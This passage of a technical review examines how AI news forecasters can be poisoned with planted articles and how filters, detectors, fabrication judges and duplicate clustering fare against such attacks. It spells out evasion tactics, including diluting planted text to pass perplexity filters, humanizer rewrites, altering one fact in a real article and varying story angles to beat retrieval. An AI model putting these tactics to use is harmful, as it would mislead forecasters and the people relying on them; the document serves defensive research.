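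Some of the differences may also come from how researchers built their test sets. For example, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) found in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* that filters benefit from cues such as the target question at the start of every PoisonedRAG passage.

### Hiding a passage in an average

Perplexity describes a whole text, so an attacker can hide a suspicious passage by surrounding it with genuine prose. If a share w of the tokens is planted, and mixing doesn't change how predictable each part is, the combined perplexity is

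PPL = (planted PPL)^w × (genuine PPL)^(1−w)

With the medians from the forecasting test, an article that is half planted and half genuine would score √(2.9 × 8.9) = 5.1. That is close to the score of 5.8 with which most of the more random articles passed the filter.

Dilution also works against a filter that rejects high-perplexity text. Suppose an attacker adds a 20-token garbled string with a perplexity of 5,000 to a genuine text of 380 tokens with a perplexity of 30. The combined text would have a perplexity of only about 39, which is within the range Thornton gives for ordinary web pages.

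Lu and Zhang suggest that mixing in genuine sentences would make planted articles harder to detect, but they didn't test it. The genuine sentences might not weaken the attack much, because a forecaster that summarises its articles would probably leave out background that has little to do with the question.

Thornton used planted documents with a similar structure but didn't test a perplexity filter on them. The attack used pairs of documents, with legitimate topics taking up 60% to 70% of one and the first half of the other. Thornton kept each document's GPT-2 perplexity below 100 while optimising it against the retriever. An embedding-based search still returned both documents in 19 of 50 trials, so an optimised attack doesn't have to produce the garbled text that high-side filters detect.

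Repetition can also lower a document's average perplexity, because a model easily predicts the second copy of a passage already in its context. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) describes a test with 100 planted and 100 genuine documents, in which repeating the planted content lowered its perplexity from the high range to that of fluent text. A filter that rejects unusually low perplexity might catch such documents if the repetition lowered their scores far enough, but the experiment covered only filtering for high perplexity.

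An operator can counter dilution by scoring an article in short windows instead of all at once, so that a planted paragraph gets its own score. Thornton notes that an earlier defence, RAGuard, filters fragments this way but has had limited success on technical documents.

Scoring windows also brings back the problem of short texts, because each score is based on fewer tokens, and it gives the filter more chances to flag a genuine article by mistake. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of windows and the errors are independent, it will flag at least one window in nearly 10% of genuine ten-window articles. To lose only 5% of genuine articles, the operator has to take the lowest window score from each genuine article in the sample and set the threshold at the 5th percentile of those scores.

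## Detectors of machine-written text and models that judge whether news is invented

A forecaster needs protection from false articles, but a perplexity filter removes articles that look machine-written. One of the planted articles in Zhang and Stadie's study reports that the Federal Trade Commission has fined Disney $2.5 billion over how it bundles its streaming services. Their rebuilt Grok system had forecast that Disney's shares would gain 1.4% over five days. After its own search found the article, it forecast a 2.4% loss.

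A language model wrote that article, and the fine it reported never happened, but neither fact implies the other. A newspaper could use a language model to report a real fine, and a person could invent one without a model. The false Walmart release of 2021, for example, appeared more than a year before ChatGPT. An operator needs different evidence to check whether a machine wrote an article than to check whether the event happened.

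### How Binoculars compares two models

Detectors that rely on raw perplexity mistake machine-written text about unusual subjects for human writing. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A scoring model that isn't given the request assigns the answer a high perplexity, as it would human writing, because "capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely appear together.

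Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for the subject by comparing the text with what a language model would have been likely to write in the same place. It works as follows:

1. Run two closely related models over the text. Hans and colleagues used Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct.
2. Take the average of −log p over the tokens that actually appear, where p is the probability from the Instruct model. This is the logarithm of the perplexity.
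3. At each position, calculate the average −log p that the Instruct model would give if Falcon-7B chose the next token. The average over all positions is the logarithm of the cross-perplexity.
4. Divide the result of step 2 by the result of step 3. A score below 0.901 counts as machine-written.

In symbols, B = log PPL / log X-PPL. Suppose a text has reached "The central bank" and only three tokens can follow, with these invented probabilities:

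| Next token | Falcon-7B | Instruct | −log p (Instruct) | Score if it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cut | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.75 |
| raised | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.916 | 0.99 |
| held | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 2.50 |

The cross-perplexity term is 0.6 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 0.916 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.921, and dividing the fourth column by this term gives the last column. A writer who keeps choosing the most likely token gets a low score. An unusual subject raises both the numerator and the denominator, so it affects the score less. The capybara text scored 0.73, well within the range for machine-written text.

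In 2024, Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's text while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human text. It can mistake human writing for machine text when language models have memorised the passage. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and 3 of 11 famous texts fell on the machine side of the threshold. Binoculars might also wrongly flag news stories that reprint familiar legal or official wording.

### Trained detectors and prompted models

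A trained detector learns the difference from examples. Developers typically build one like this:

1. Collect texts by people and texts by many language models, ideally on the same subjects, so that the detector can't rely on the topic.
2. Adjust the weights of a pretrained language model until it gives machine-written texts high scores and human texts low ones.
3. Set a threshold using human texts that played no part in the training.
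4. Score new articles, splitting long ones into segments. Pangram, a commercial detector, labels an article "mixed" if some segments look human and others look machine-written.

General-purpose models can now detect machine-written text with only a written instruction. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested the detector Pangram 4.1 and ten general-purpose models on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. Pangram caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 English texts by people. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also caught 97% and wrongly flagged one human text. This ability is recent, since on a smaller sample GPT-4o, from 2024, classified prose correctly 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

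One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker. The researchers also left some human texts out of the false-positive test, including all non-English texts and web pages with machine-written summaries attached. With those texts included, Pangram still classified 99.9% of the human documents correctly.

In their own test, Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays by non-native English speakers, and correcting the grammar made no difference. They cite a 2023 test in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of such essays as machine-written. The collection that Desai and colleagues used includes 657 essays by people learning English.

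False-positive rates vary more in ordinary archives:

- Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, found that Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, or 0.1%.
- In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), a detector flagged between 0% and 2.2% of papers a month from before generative AI tools were popular.
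- *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 14.9% of original research abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and that its competitor GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some of those abstracts may really contain machine-written text.

Desai and colleagues also tested five general-purpose models on 1,000 American news articles from November 2026, after all five models had been released. Pangram had labelled 188 of the articles machine-written and 812 human. The models flagged 75% to 100% of the articles labelled machine-written. Four of them flagged 0.5% to 5% of those labelled human, and the fifth, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, flagged 21%. These figures measure only agreement with Pangram, because nobody verified who wrote the articles.

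An operator could choose which kind of detector to use based on price. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram, at Pangram's standard price of 5 cents per 100 words. Using Pangram to check the five 220-word passages that Zhang and Stadie's simplest forecaster reads would cost 55 cents, while the forecast cost about 0.3 cents.

### Rewriting, editing and translation

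Before publishing a machine-written article, an attacker can run it through a "humanizer", a commercial program that rewrites text to evade detectors. The evidence on how well humanizers work is contradictory. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram and GPTZero both missed more than 96% of machine-written abstracts after a humanizer called Undetectable AI had rewritten them.

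A public leaderboard gave a very different result for the same company's tool in October 2026. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) reports that seven commercial detectors gave the tool's output an average probability of 0.13 of being human. Output from another humanizer, writehuman, averaged 0.96. The leaderboard and the other test used different texts, and the detectors or the tools may have changed between them, so an operator can't assume that an earlier miss rate still holds.

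Each of the 11 commercial humanizers on the leaderboard also altered or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. This is a serious flaw for an honest user, but it should matter much less to someone whose figures are invented.

Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on 92 passages from American federal agencies, including speeches and press releases from the Federal Reserve. Each passage also had a machine-written version with the same content in deliberately stereotypical AI prose, and four further rewrites by a humanizer. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

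| Detector | Machine-written version | After humanizing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| RADAR | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Jev | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Fast-DetectGPT is another method based on a model's token probabilities. The RoBERTa classifier dates from the time of GPT-2, and RADAR is a detector trained against a paraphrasing program. Jev is a general-purpose model that gives a probability for each possible answer to a question. Jev did best by far, but at a threshold of 0.5 it labelled 24% of the human originals as machine-written.

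On the 38 passages that 2026 models had rewritten, the two probability-based methods scored below chance, at 0.37 and 0.39. They tended to rate the agencies' original text as more likely to be machine-written than the models' rewrites. A forecaster that used either method on a question about interest rates might discard the Federal Reserve's statement and keep a machine-written paraphrase.

These texts are harder to detect than most planted articles would be, because the machine was rewording human writing. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT caught 91% to 94% of directly generated text but only 15% to 31% of human text that a model had rewritten, both at a 1% false positive rate.

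Translation has a similar effect. Russell and colleagues translated 300 English newspaper articles into 12 languages and ran Pangram on the translations. Its verdicts matched those on the originals 83% of the time, and the mismatches were mostly machine-written articles that Pangram labelled human after translation. Binoculars rarely flags human text in Bulgarian or Urdu, but it misses much of the machine-written text in those languages and in Russian and Arabic.

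An attacker could also have a person rewrite the model's article. Desai and colleagues tested this on 50 short stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. When asked who came up with the ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 answered correctly for 98% of the stories, Claude Opus 5.5 for 64% and Gemini 4 Argon for 30%. They didn't repeat the test with news. The models treated precise factual detail as a sign that a person had come up with the ideas, and planted articles are full of such detail.

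### Watermarks and labels

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's developer adds to its output. In one well-known design, it works as follows:

1. Before the model picks each token, a secret key and the preceding token determine a "green" share of the vocabulary, say half.
2. The software slightly raises the probability of the green tokens.
3. To test a text, someone with the key reconstructs the green lists and counts the green tokens, G, among all T tokens.
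4. They calculate z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)), where γ is the green share. A high value means that the pattern is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

A 400-token text without a watermark should contain about 200 green tokens if γ is 0.5. If a text contains 260, z is 60/10 = 6, a score that about one unwatermarked text in a billion would reach by chance. No other kind of detector has a false-positive rate this clear.

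However, a watermark identifies only text from a model whose developer added one. Adding a watermark requires full control over the model, as Hans and colleagues point out. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out, and Lu and Zhang's planted articles came from such a model. A forecaster's operator would also need every developer's key or access to its checking service.

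Labelling laws have a similar gap. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to mark AI output in a machine-readable way and publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The disclosure duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore publish a reviewed AI article without a label, and an attacker has no reason to add one.

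### Detection scores of the planted articles

Zhang and Stadie calculated a Binoculars score for each of their planted articles and compared it with the range of scores for genuine news. They didn't use the score to select articles.

On the stock questions, 75%, 56%, 59% and 66% of the planted articles in the four time windows fell inside the genuine range, as did 226 of the 230 articles drafted for the prediction-market questions. A filter that removed everything outside the range would have caught 25% to 44% of the planted stock articles, depending on the window, and fewer than 2% of the prediction-market articles.

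Cohere's Command A wrote nearly all of the stock articles from a short brief. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the market articles after reading five genuine passages about the question, which may have made its style more like real news.

This was a weak version of Binoculars, because Zhang and Stadie computed the scores with two small GPT-2 models instead of the Falcon models. The stock articles had also passed an earlier check on eight features of style, such as sentence length and the density of numerals, and that check probably removed the most obviously artificial ones. Zhang and Stadie report no results for a trained detector or a prompted frontier model, either of which might catch most of these articles, judging by the results of Desai and colleagues.

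### Machine-written text in real newspapers

Screening out machine-written text would discard a lot of genuine news even if the detector were perfect, because newspapers publish such text. Russell and colleagues ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It labelled 5.2% of them machine-written and 3.9% mixed. Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, but another detector, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 88% of a sample of 1,000 articles.

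The share varied widely:

| Articles | Machine-written or mixed |
|---|---|
| Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |

Rates were high for stories about weather, technology and health, and low for stories about war and crime. Ownership explained some of the differences. Two newspaper chains had rates above 15%, while two other owners had rates below 1%.

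These figures are more than a year old, and the share has probably risen. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that growth is accelerating. That estimate covers the whole web, so it doesn't give a current figure for newspapers. It also corrects for the detector's mistakes. The uncorrected share was substantially higher, even for the years before commercial language models.

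In the earlier example, 100 of 50,000 retrieved articles are planted. Suppose a detector catches 97 of them and is never wrong about whether a genuine article contains machine-written text. If 9.1% of the genuine articles do, it will also flag about 4,540 of those. Only 2% of the articles it flags will be planted, even though all of them contain machine-written text.

Machine authorship is some evidence that an article is inaccurate. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled machine-written and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one unsupported claim in 41% of the articles labelled machine-written and 5% of those labelled human-written. Typical errors were made-up quotes, wrong statistics and misdated events.

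An operator might therefore give machine-written articles slightly less weight. Removing them would be a poor way to remove errors, because articles labelled human-written are much more common. If the two error rates held across the whole collection, excluding mixed articles, only about a third of the articles with errors would be machine-written. The forecaster would also lose the articles without such errors, which made up 59% of the machine-written articles in the check.

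An operator can also infer little from the absence of a label. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, only 7 disclosed any use of AI.

### Asking a model whether the news is invented

A fabrication judge is a language model that decides whether a passage reports an invented event. Zhang and Stadie gave the judge one passage at a time, along with the current date, and asked whether the passage was fabricated. They instructed the judge to look at the content and not the dates, and gave it no search tool. They tested four models on 195 sets, each with one planted passage and four genuine ones.

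| Judge | Planted passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| All four | 98% | 46% |

Planted passages made up a fifth of the total and about 35% of the flagged passages. If only 1 in 500 passages were planted, as in the earlier example, they would make up 0.4% of the flagged passages.

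The judges fail because they can't confirm events that happened after their training data ends. When Zhang and Stadie asked the forecasting models about some 20 dated events from 2026 without letting them search, every model answered "unknown" every time. Neither a real fine from last week nor an invented one is in the training data, so a model can only judge whether the story sounds plausible, and much real news is surprising. The wide range in the last column suggests that the models differ mainly in how readily they treat unfamiliar news as invented.

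The models did much better when they could compare passages. When told that exactly one of the five was fabricated, they identified it 94% of the time. The invented stories evidently differ from real news in some way the models can recognise, perhaps because they are more dramatic or fit the question too neatly. A judge that ranked passages by how suspicious they seem might therefore discard less genuine news than one that answers yes or no. Zhang and Stadie didn't test this as a filter, and on a day without an attack the most suspicious passage would be genuine.

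### The judge as a filter

Zhang and Stadie then had the forecasting model screen its own evidence. It judged each of the five retrieved passages separately, dropped those it classified as fabricated and forecast from the rest. In 5% of cases it dropped all five and forecast from the question alone. They used three of the models, leaving out Claude Sonnet 5, which was the most likely to classify passages as fabricated.

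On 100 stock questions, the filter cut the basic attack's reversal rate from 74% to 23%, close to the 20% rate when the search hadn't returned the planted article. On stock questions from ForecastBench, the rate fell from 67% to 17%. With three planted articles among the five passages, the rate was 31% with the filter and 76% without it.

A simpler form of judging didn't help. One of the five single-search systems in the study grades each passage as correct, ambiguous or incorrect and can drop the incorrect ones. With the planted article in its evidence, it reversed 84% of opposed forecasts, compared with 83% for the system with a plain embedding search.

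The filter discarded a great deal of genuine news as well:

| Type of passage | Removed by the filter |
|---|---|
| Invented article | 99.7% |
| Genuine fresh article, new to the system | 47% |
| Genuine article with one fact altered | 35% |
| Genuine passages in the search results | 34% |

Losing the fresh articles may matter most, because a forecaster searches the news to find developments it doesn't yet know about.

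On days without an attack, turning on the filter changed 27% of the forecaster's decisions (up, down or no call). Running the unfiltered forecaster a second time changed 18%, so the filter accounts for about 9 percentage points. The filter also made the forecaster less confident. Of the forecasts that had been confident enough to act on, only 37% stayed confident and kept the same direction.

The filter didn't measurably reduce accuracy on clean news, but this is only weak reassurance. Without the filter, the forecaster got the direction of these stocks right only 48% of the time, which is no better than chance, so it had little accuracy to lose. A test on questions where news clearly improves forecasts would better show how much the filter reduces accuracy.

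### A real article with one fact altered

An attacker who knows about the judge can start from a real article. Zhang and Stadie took 46 genuine articles and had a model change one fact in each, such as a figure, so that the article supported the attacker's side. They checked that nothing else had changed and that the result still read as news.

The filter removed 35% of the altered articles and almost exactly the same share of genuine passages, so it apparently didn't distinguish between them. The reversal rate was 32% with and without the filter.

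The altered articles were less persuasive than invented ones, which reversed 74% of opposed forecasts when no filter was used. Since 17% to 20% of such forecasts reverse without any planted article, the alteration itself probably raised the reversal rate by only 12 to 15 percentage points. But the search returned altered articles more often, in 26% of runs compared with 17% for invented ones. The filter therefore forces the attacker to use a weaker attack, but does not detect it.

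Altering a real article has a drawback for the attacker, because the original is usually still online. A filter that found both versions could compare them and detect that one figure differs, but a model that judges each passage alone can't.

### Giving the judge a search tool

A judge with search access could check recent events. For the Disney article, it could look for the fine in the Federal Trade Commission's announcements. Zhang and Stadie didn't test such a judge as a filter, but parts of their study suggest how one might perform.

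Before using a planted article, the researchers searched the web for any real report of the invented event, including reports from the 30 days after the forecast date. The search found possible matches for 19 of the stock articles, which a person then reviewed, and none for the rest. A judge with the same search tool would probably have found no confirmation for most of the planted articles. But a judge working live can't consult later coverage, so a genuine exclusive from a small newspaper would also lack confirmation on the first day.

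The closest thing they tested to a judge with search is the supervisor in the rebuilt AIA Forecaster, which runs its own searches when the agents disagree. When the system searched normally, the supervisor replaced the agents' average in 15 of 180 runs. In 11 of those, it moved the forecast towards the planted article, which its own searches had returned each time. The supervisor's task was to resolve disagreements, so a judge told to verify the event might do better, but it would still need to exclude the article under review from its search results.

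A sensible version of this filter would first look for an announcement from the organisation that would have had to make one, such as a regulator, a court or the company itself. If a regulator publishes all its fines and the reported fine is not among them, that is strong evidence against the article. If the article relies on unnamed sources, the lack of an announcement is much weaker evidence, and reducing the article's weight is safer than removing it.

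The attacker can respond by publishing several reports of the same invented event, so that a search for confirmation finds them. The judging model would then have to determine whether the matching articles come from separate newsrooms or from one person.

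## Near-duplicates and signs of coordinated publishing

Four reports of the same fine may come from four newsrooms that each confirmed it, or from one person who published it four times. A forecaster should become more confident with each separate confirmation but not with each copy, so a filter has to identify which articles share an origin.

### How copies inflate a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability that a regulator has fined a company. Each outlet would report the fine with probability 0.7 if it happened and 0.3 if it didn't, so each independent report multiplies the odds by 7/3.

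1. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11.
2. One report raises the odds to 0.26, which is a probability of 21%.
3. Four independent reports raise them to (1/9) × (7/3)⁴ = 3.29, which is 77%.

If three of the outlets copied the first, they would have run the story whether or not it was true, so the right answer is still 21%.

Small models respond to the number of articles. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, one planted article reversed 56% of the forecasts that had opposed its claim, and ten reversed 89%, even though a single model had written them all. A single article may be enough to sway frontier models. When Zhang and Stadie showed one invented article to models that had confidently forecast the opposite, 76% of the forecasts reversed, and three articles about the same event reversed no more. For these models, extra articles matter mainly because they make the search more likely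 to find at least one.

This limits how much duplicate detection can help. If a filter had merged Lu and Zhang's five planted articles into one, the reversal rate might have fallen from 74% to about 56%, which is still high.

### Finding shared wording

The standard method breaks each article into shingles, which are overlapping sequences of a few words. The Jaccard similarity of two articles is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in both:

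J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The sentence "the regulator fined the company on Monday" has five three-word shingles. Changing "Monday" to "Tuesday" alters only the last one, so the two versions share four of six distinct shingles and have a similarity of 0.67. Changing "company" to "firm" instead alters three, which lowers the similarity to 2/8, or 0.25. Changing a single word in a full article lowers the similarity far less.

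A forecaster that reads ten articles has 45 pairs to compare, so it can calculate every similarity directly. This is harder for an archive like Lu and Zhang's, whose 17.4 million articles form about 150 trillion pairs. Lu and Zhang removed duplicates only by web address, so a wire story on twenty newspapers' sites would have stayed in the archive as twenty articles.

MinHash makes the larger search practical:

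1. Apply a hash function, which turns each shingle into an effectively random number, and keep the smallest number for each article.
2. Repeat this with 100 different hash functions, so that each article has a signature of 100 numbers.
3. Divide each signature into b bands of r numbers.
4. Compare two articles in full only if all the numbers in at least one band match.

The probability that two articles have the same number at any given position in the signature is their Jaccard similarity, s. This is because every shingle in the two articles combined is equally likely to produce the smallest number, and the numbers match only if both articles contain that shingle.

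All r numbers in a band therefore match with probability sʳ, and no band matches with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. The chance of finding the pair is

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

With r = 5 and b = 20, two documents with a similarity of 0.8 match in any given band with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328. The chance that they match in none of the 20 bands is 0.672²⁰, or about 0.0004, so the method finds the pair with probability 0.9996.

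| Jaccard similarity | Chance of finding the pair |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.006 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 |

Editors often shorten wire stories, which lowers their Jaccard similarity to the original. If a newspaper prints only the first half of a story, the two versions have a similarity of about 0.5, and these settings would miss the pair more than half the time. For a handful of retrieved articles, a better measure is containment, the share of the shorter article's shingles that also appear in the longer one, which would be 1 in this example.

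### Matching paraphrases

A language model can reword an article so thoroughly that few shingles survive. To find such copies, an operator can convert each article into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate the cosine similarity of each pair:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

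The similarity threshold is difficult to choose. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) count passages as near-duplicates when their cosine similarity is at least 0.98. In their tests on clean evidence, this step removed an average of 2.2 passages per question when they added nearly identical copies of correct passages, but none when they added paraphrases instead.

A lower threshold would catch more paraphrases, but it would also merge independent reports. Two journalists at the same press conference will write about the same people, figures and decisions, so their articles will have similar embeddings, which don't capture how each writer got the information. An operator could set the threshold using pairs of articles whose origins are known, including some that different newsrooms reported separately.

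### Signals beyond the text

Websites also carry technical traces of who runs them. One is the analytics code, an account number that owners put on their pages to collect visitor statistics. Two sites with the same code probably have the same operator. Publication times and links can suggest coordination too, but each of these signals can have an innocent explanation.

| Shared feature | Innocent explanation |
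|---|---|
| Server address | Unrelated customers of one hosting company |
| Analytics or advertising code | Newspapers in the same chain |
| Publication within minutes | A wire story, or a press release with an embargo |
| Links to the same page | An official document that every report cites |

A match is stronger evidence of common control when the shared feature is rare. Thousands of sites may share a large hosting company's server address, but an analytics code that appears on only six sites is strong evidence that they are run together. The forecaster's operator shouldn't count those six sites as separate newsrooms, though common control doesn't show that their articles are false.

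Shared links need careful interpretation because people also link to pages they dispute. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) examined 153 notes that users of X had attached to posts and that linked to a Russian propaganda network. Most of the notes used the links to expose false claims. A filter that grouped sources by shared links alone would have grouped these fact-checkers with the propagandists.

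An attacker can avoid most of these signals by using separate hosts, leaving out analytics codes and spreading publication over several days. The checks are therefore better at finding large, long-running networks than at finding a few sites created for one question.

### Estimating who copied whom

Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava (2009) developed a statistical approach to source dependence in *Integrating Conflicting Data*. It relies on the fact that a question usually has one true answer and many possible false ones, so two careful sources will often agree on the truth without copying but are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

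Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time, there are ten equally likely wrong answers to each question, and a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other source. The model then gives these results:

| What the two sources do | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|
| Give the same true answer | × 1.2 |
| Give the same false answer | × 40 |
| Give different answers | × 0.2 |

One shared error is about as strong a sign of copying as twenty shared true answers. Identifying errors requires knowing the true answers, which are hard to estimate without knowing which sources copied. The method therefore estimates the answers, each source's accuracy and the probability of copying in turn, and repeats this until the estimates settle. It can also estimate which source copied from the other, because a copier's accuracy may differ between the answers the two sources share and the rest of its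 answers.

The last step is to give the copier's vote less weight. If there is a 90% chance that the second source copies 80% of its answers, its vote counts for 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 of an independent vote.

In news, shared errors might include the same misspelled name or the same wrong total. The method needs many overlapping claims to work well, so it is more useful for outlets with large archives. It provides little evidence about two new sites that have each published one relevant article.

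### Counting a cluster once

Most copied news is legitimate. Newspapers pay agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press for stories they can reprint, and many print them with few changes. A filter that deleted every cluster of near-duplicates would remove some of the most widely reported genuine news.

It is usually better to count a cluster once. The operator keeps one article, preferably from the outlet that wrote it, and records how many other outlets carried it. Removing the copies loses little information, because a newspaper that reprints a wire story has rarely checked it independently, and it makes room for other articles.

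Clustering also helps with genuine articles in which an attacker has altered one fact. In a 400-word article with five-word shingles, changing one word affects at most five of the 396 shingles, so the original and the altered version would have a similarity of about 0.975. MinHash would almost certainly put them in the same cluster if the operator had collected both. The filter would still have to compare the names and figures in the two versions before discarding either, or it might keep the false one.

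An operator could also require that two or more separate clusters report an event before the forecaster acts on it. Lu and Zhang recommend corroboration from sources of independent origin. Zhang and Stadie note that this rule would force an attacker to plant several reports that appear independent, but that nobody has measured how much genuine news it would discard. It would certainly delay real exclusives.

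### Filters that delete clusters

Researchers working on question answering have mostly deleted suspicious clusters, on the assumption that planted passages resemble one another more closely than genuine ones do. Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, found an average cosine similarity of 0.976 among planted passages and 0.309 among genuine ones in a collection of web passages.

The gap is probably much smaller in news. For each question in that collection, Kim and colleagues had one genuine passage that held the answer and several that were only loosely related. Genuine articles about the same court ruling would be far more alike.

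*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) divides the retrieved passages into two groups by embedding similarity. It also checks how much wording the passages in a group share, to avoid deleting genuine passages grouped with a single planted one. A language model then discards any remaining passages that conflict with information from its training.

A single planted passage forms no cluster, so TrustRAG relies mostly on the model's own knowledge to counter it. In one such test, 68% of the answers from a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model were the attacker's. Clustering alone reduced this to 54%, and adding the knowledge check reduced it to 13%. A forecaster could expect little help from the knowledge check, because a model has no knowledge of last week's events. TrustRAG can also delete far too many documents. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it removed 91% of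 retrieved documents in one test without an attack.

The filter that Kim and colleagues built, RAGDefender, first estimates how many passages are planted. For questions that a single passage can answer, it works as follows:

1. Divide the passages into two groups by embedding similarity.
2. Find the five most prominent terms and count the passages that contain more than half of them.
3. If most passages do, take the size of the larger group as the number planted. Otherwise, take the size of the smaller group.
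4. Remove that number of passages, starting with those that appear most often among the most similar pairs.

When planted passages outnumbered genuine ones by four to one, the filter cut the attack's success rate against Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89% to 2%. When the attacker tried to make the planted passages less alike, the attack succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 97% against an undefended system.

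However, the rule for estimating the number of planted passages seems badly suited to news. Each group contains at least one passage, so the filter removes something from every set of results, even when there is no attack. When most of the retrieved articles cover one event, they will share its main terms, and the filter will delete as many articles as the larger group contains. This may do little harm in question answering, where one good passage can be enough, and Kim and colleagues found an accuracy loss of at most 2% without an attack. But they warn that results may be inconsistent when there are more than ten passages, and each agent in the rebuilt AIA Forecaster reads about 22.

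GuardRAG is more cautious. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates and then deletes at most one cluster, which must contain at least three passages. If several clusters qualify, it deletes the one with the highest score:

score = relevance to the question × log(number of passages + 1) / average distance from the cluster's centre

Against five planted passages per question, the filter removed 87% to 100% of them, depending on the attack and the set of questions. Jiao and colleagues also tested it on clean evidence:

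| Clean evidence | Correct answers | Genuine passages removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 90% | 11% |
| With near-identical copies added | 90% | 27% |
| With paraphrases added | 72% | 36% |

The extra removals in the second row did no harm, because they were mostly redundant copies. The third row is more worrying for a forecaster. The duplicate check missed honest paraphrases, and the filter then deleted them as suspicious because they formed a tight cluster. News sites often rewrite each other's stories, so their articles would probably form similar clusters.

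Jiao and colleagues also split the five planted passages into groups of three and two with different content, and the filter still removed 99% of them. Since it deletes only one cluster, it must usually have put both groups together, so they were evidently not different enough to test the defence. When an attacker could see the filter's decisions and chose the passages accordingly, the filter removed only 72% of them, and the attack succeeded 23% of the time. The filter can also miss one or two planted articles, because they are too few to reach the minimum cluster size on their own, and a single planted article can be enough to reverse a forecast.

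### More copies or more variety

Zhang and Stadie used their single-search forecaster to test whether an attacker gains more from extra copies of one story or from different stories about the same event. About 20% of opposed forecasts reversed even when the search found none of the planted articles.

| Planted articles | Runs that retrieved at least one | Opposed forecasts that reversed |
|---|---|---|
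| **Paraphrases, 75 questions** | | |
| 1 | 21% | 28% |
| 2 | 28% | 37% |
| 4 | 27% | 29% |
| 8 | 28% | 29% |
| **Different angles, 44 questions** | | |
| 1 | 25% | 26% |
| 4 from the same angle | 25% | 25% |
| 4 from different angles | 59% | 42% |

Paraphrases add little because they match the same search query, so if one ranks too low, the others probably do too. Stories about earnings, a rival company or the wider economy can match different queries. The varied articles shared no more words with the question than the original did, so the gain didn't come from repeating the question's keywords. The effect on retrieval is clear, but 44 questions are too few to establish that the rise in reversals from 26% to 42% is real.

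Lu and Zhang, by contrast, found that the reversal rate kept rising as they added articles. Their articles already varied, though, because the writing model used eight formats, including a breaking report, an expert discussion and a regional reaction. Their forecaster also kept up to ten articles, while Zhang and Stadie's read five passages.

Once a search has retrieved planted pages, different pages can also persuade an agent more than copies of one page. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked agents for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced up to three of the ten search results with pages promoting a chosen product or service. The agent using Gemini 3 Flash recommended the promoted option in 39% of cases after one planted page, 55% after two different pages and 77% after three. Repeating a single page made almost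 no difference. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the repeated page relied on false institutional authority while the varied ones imitated an institution, a news site and a forum.

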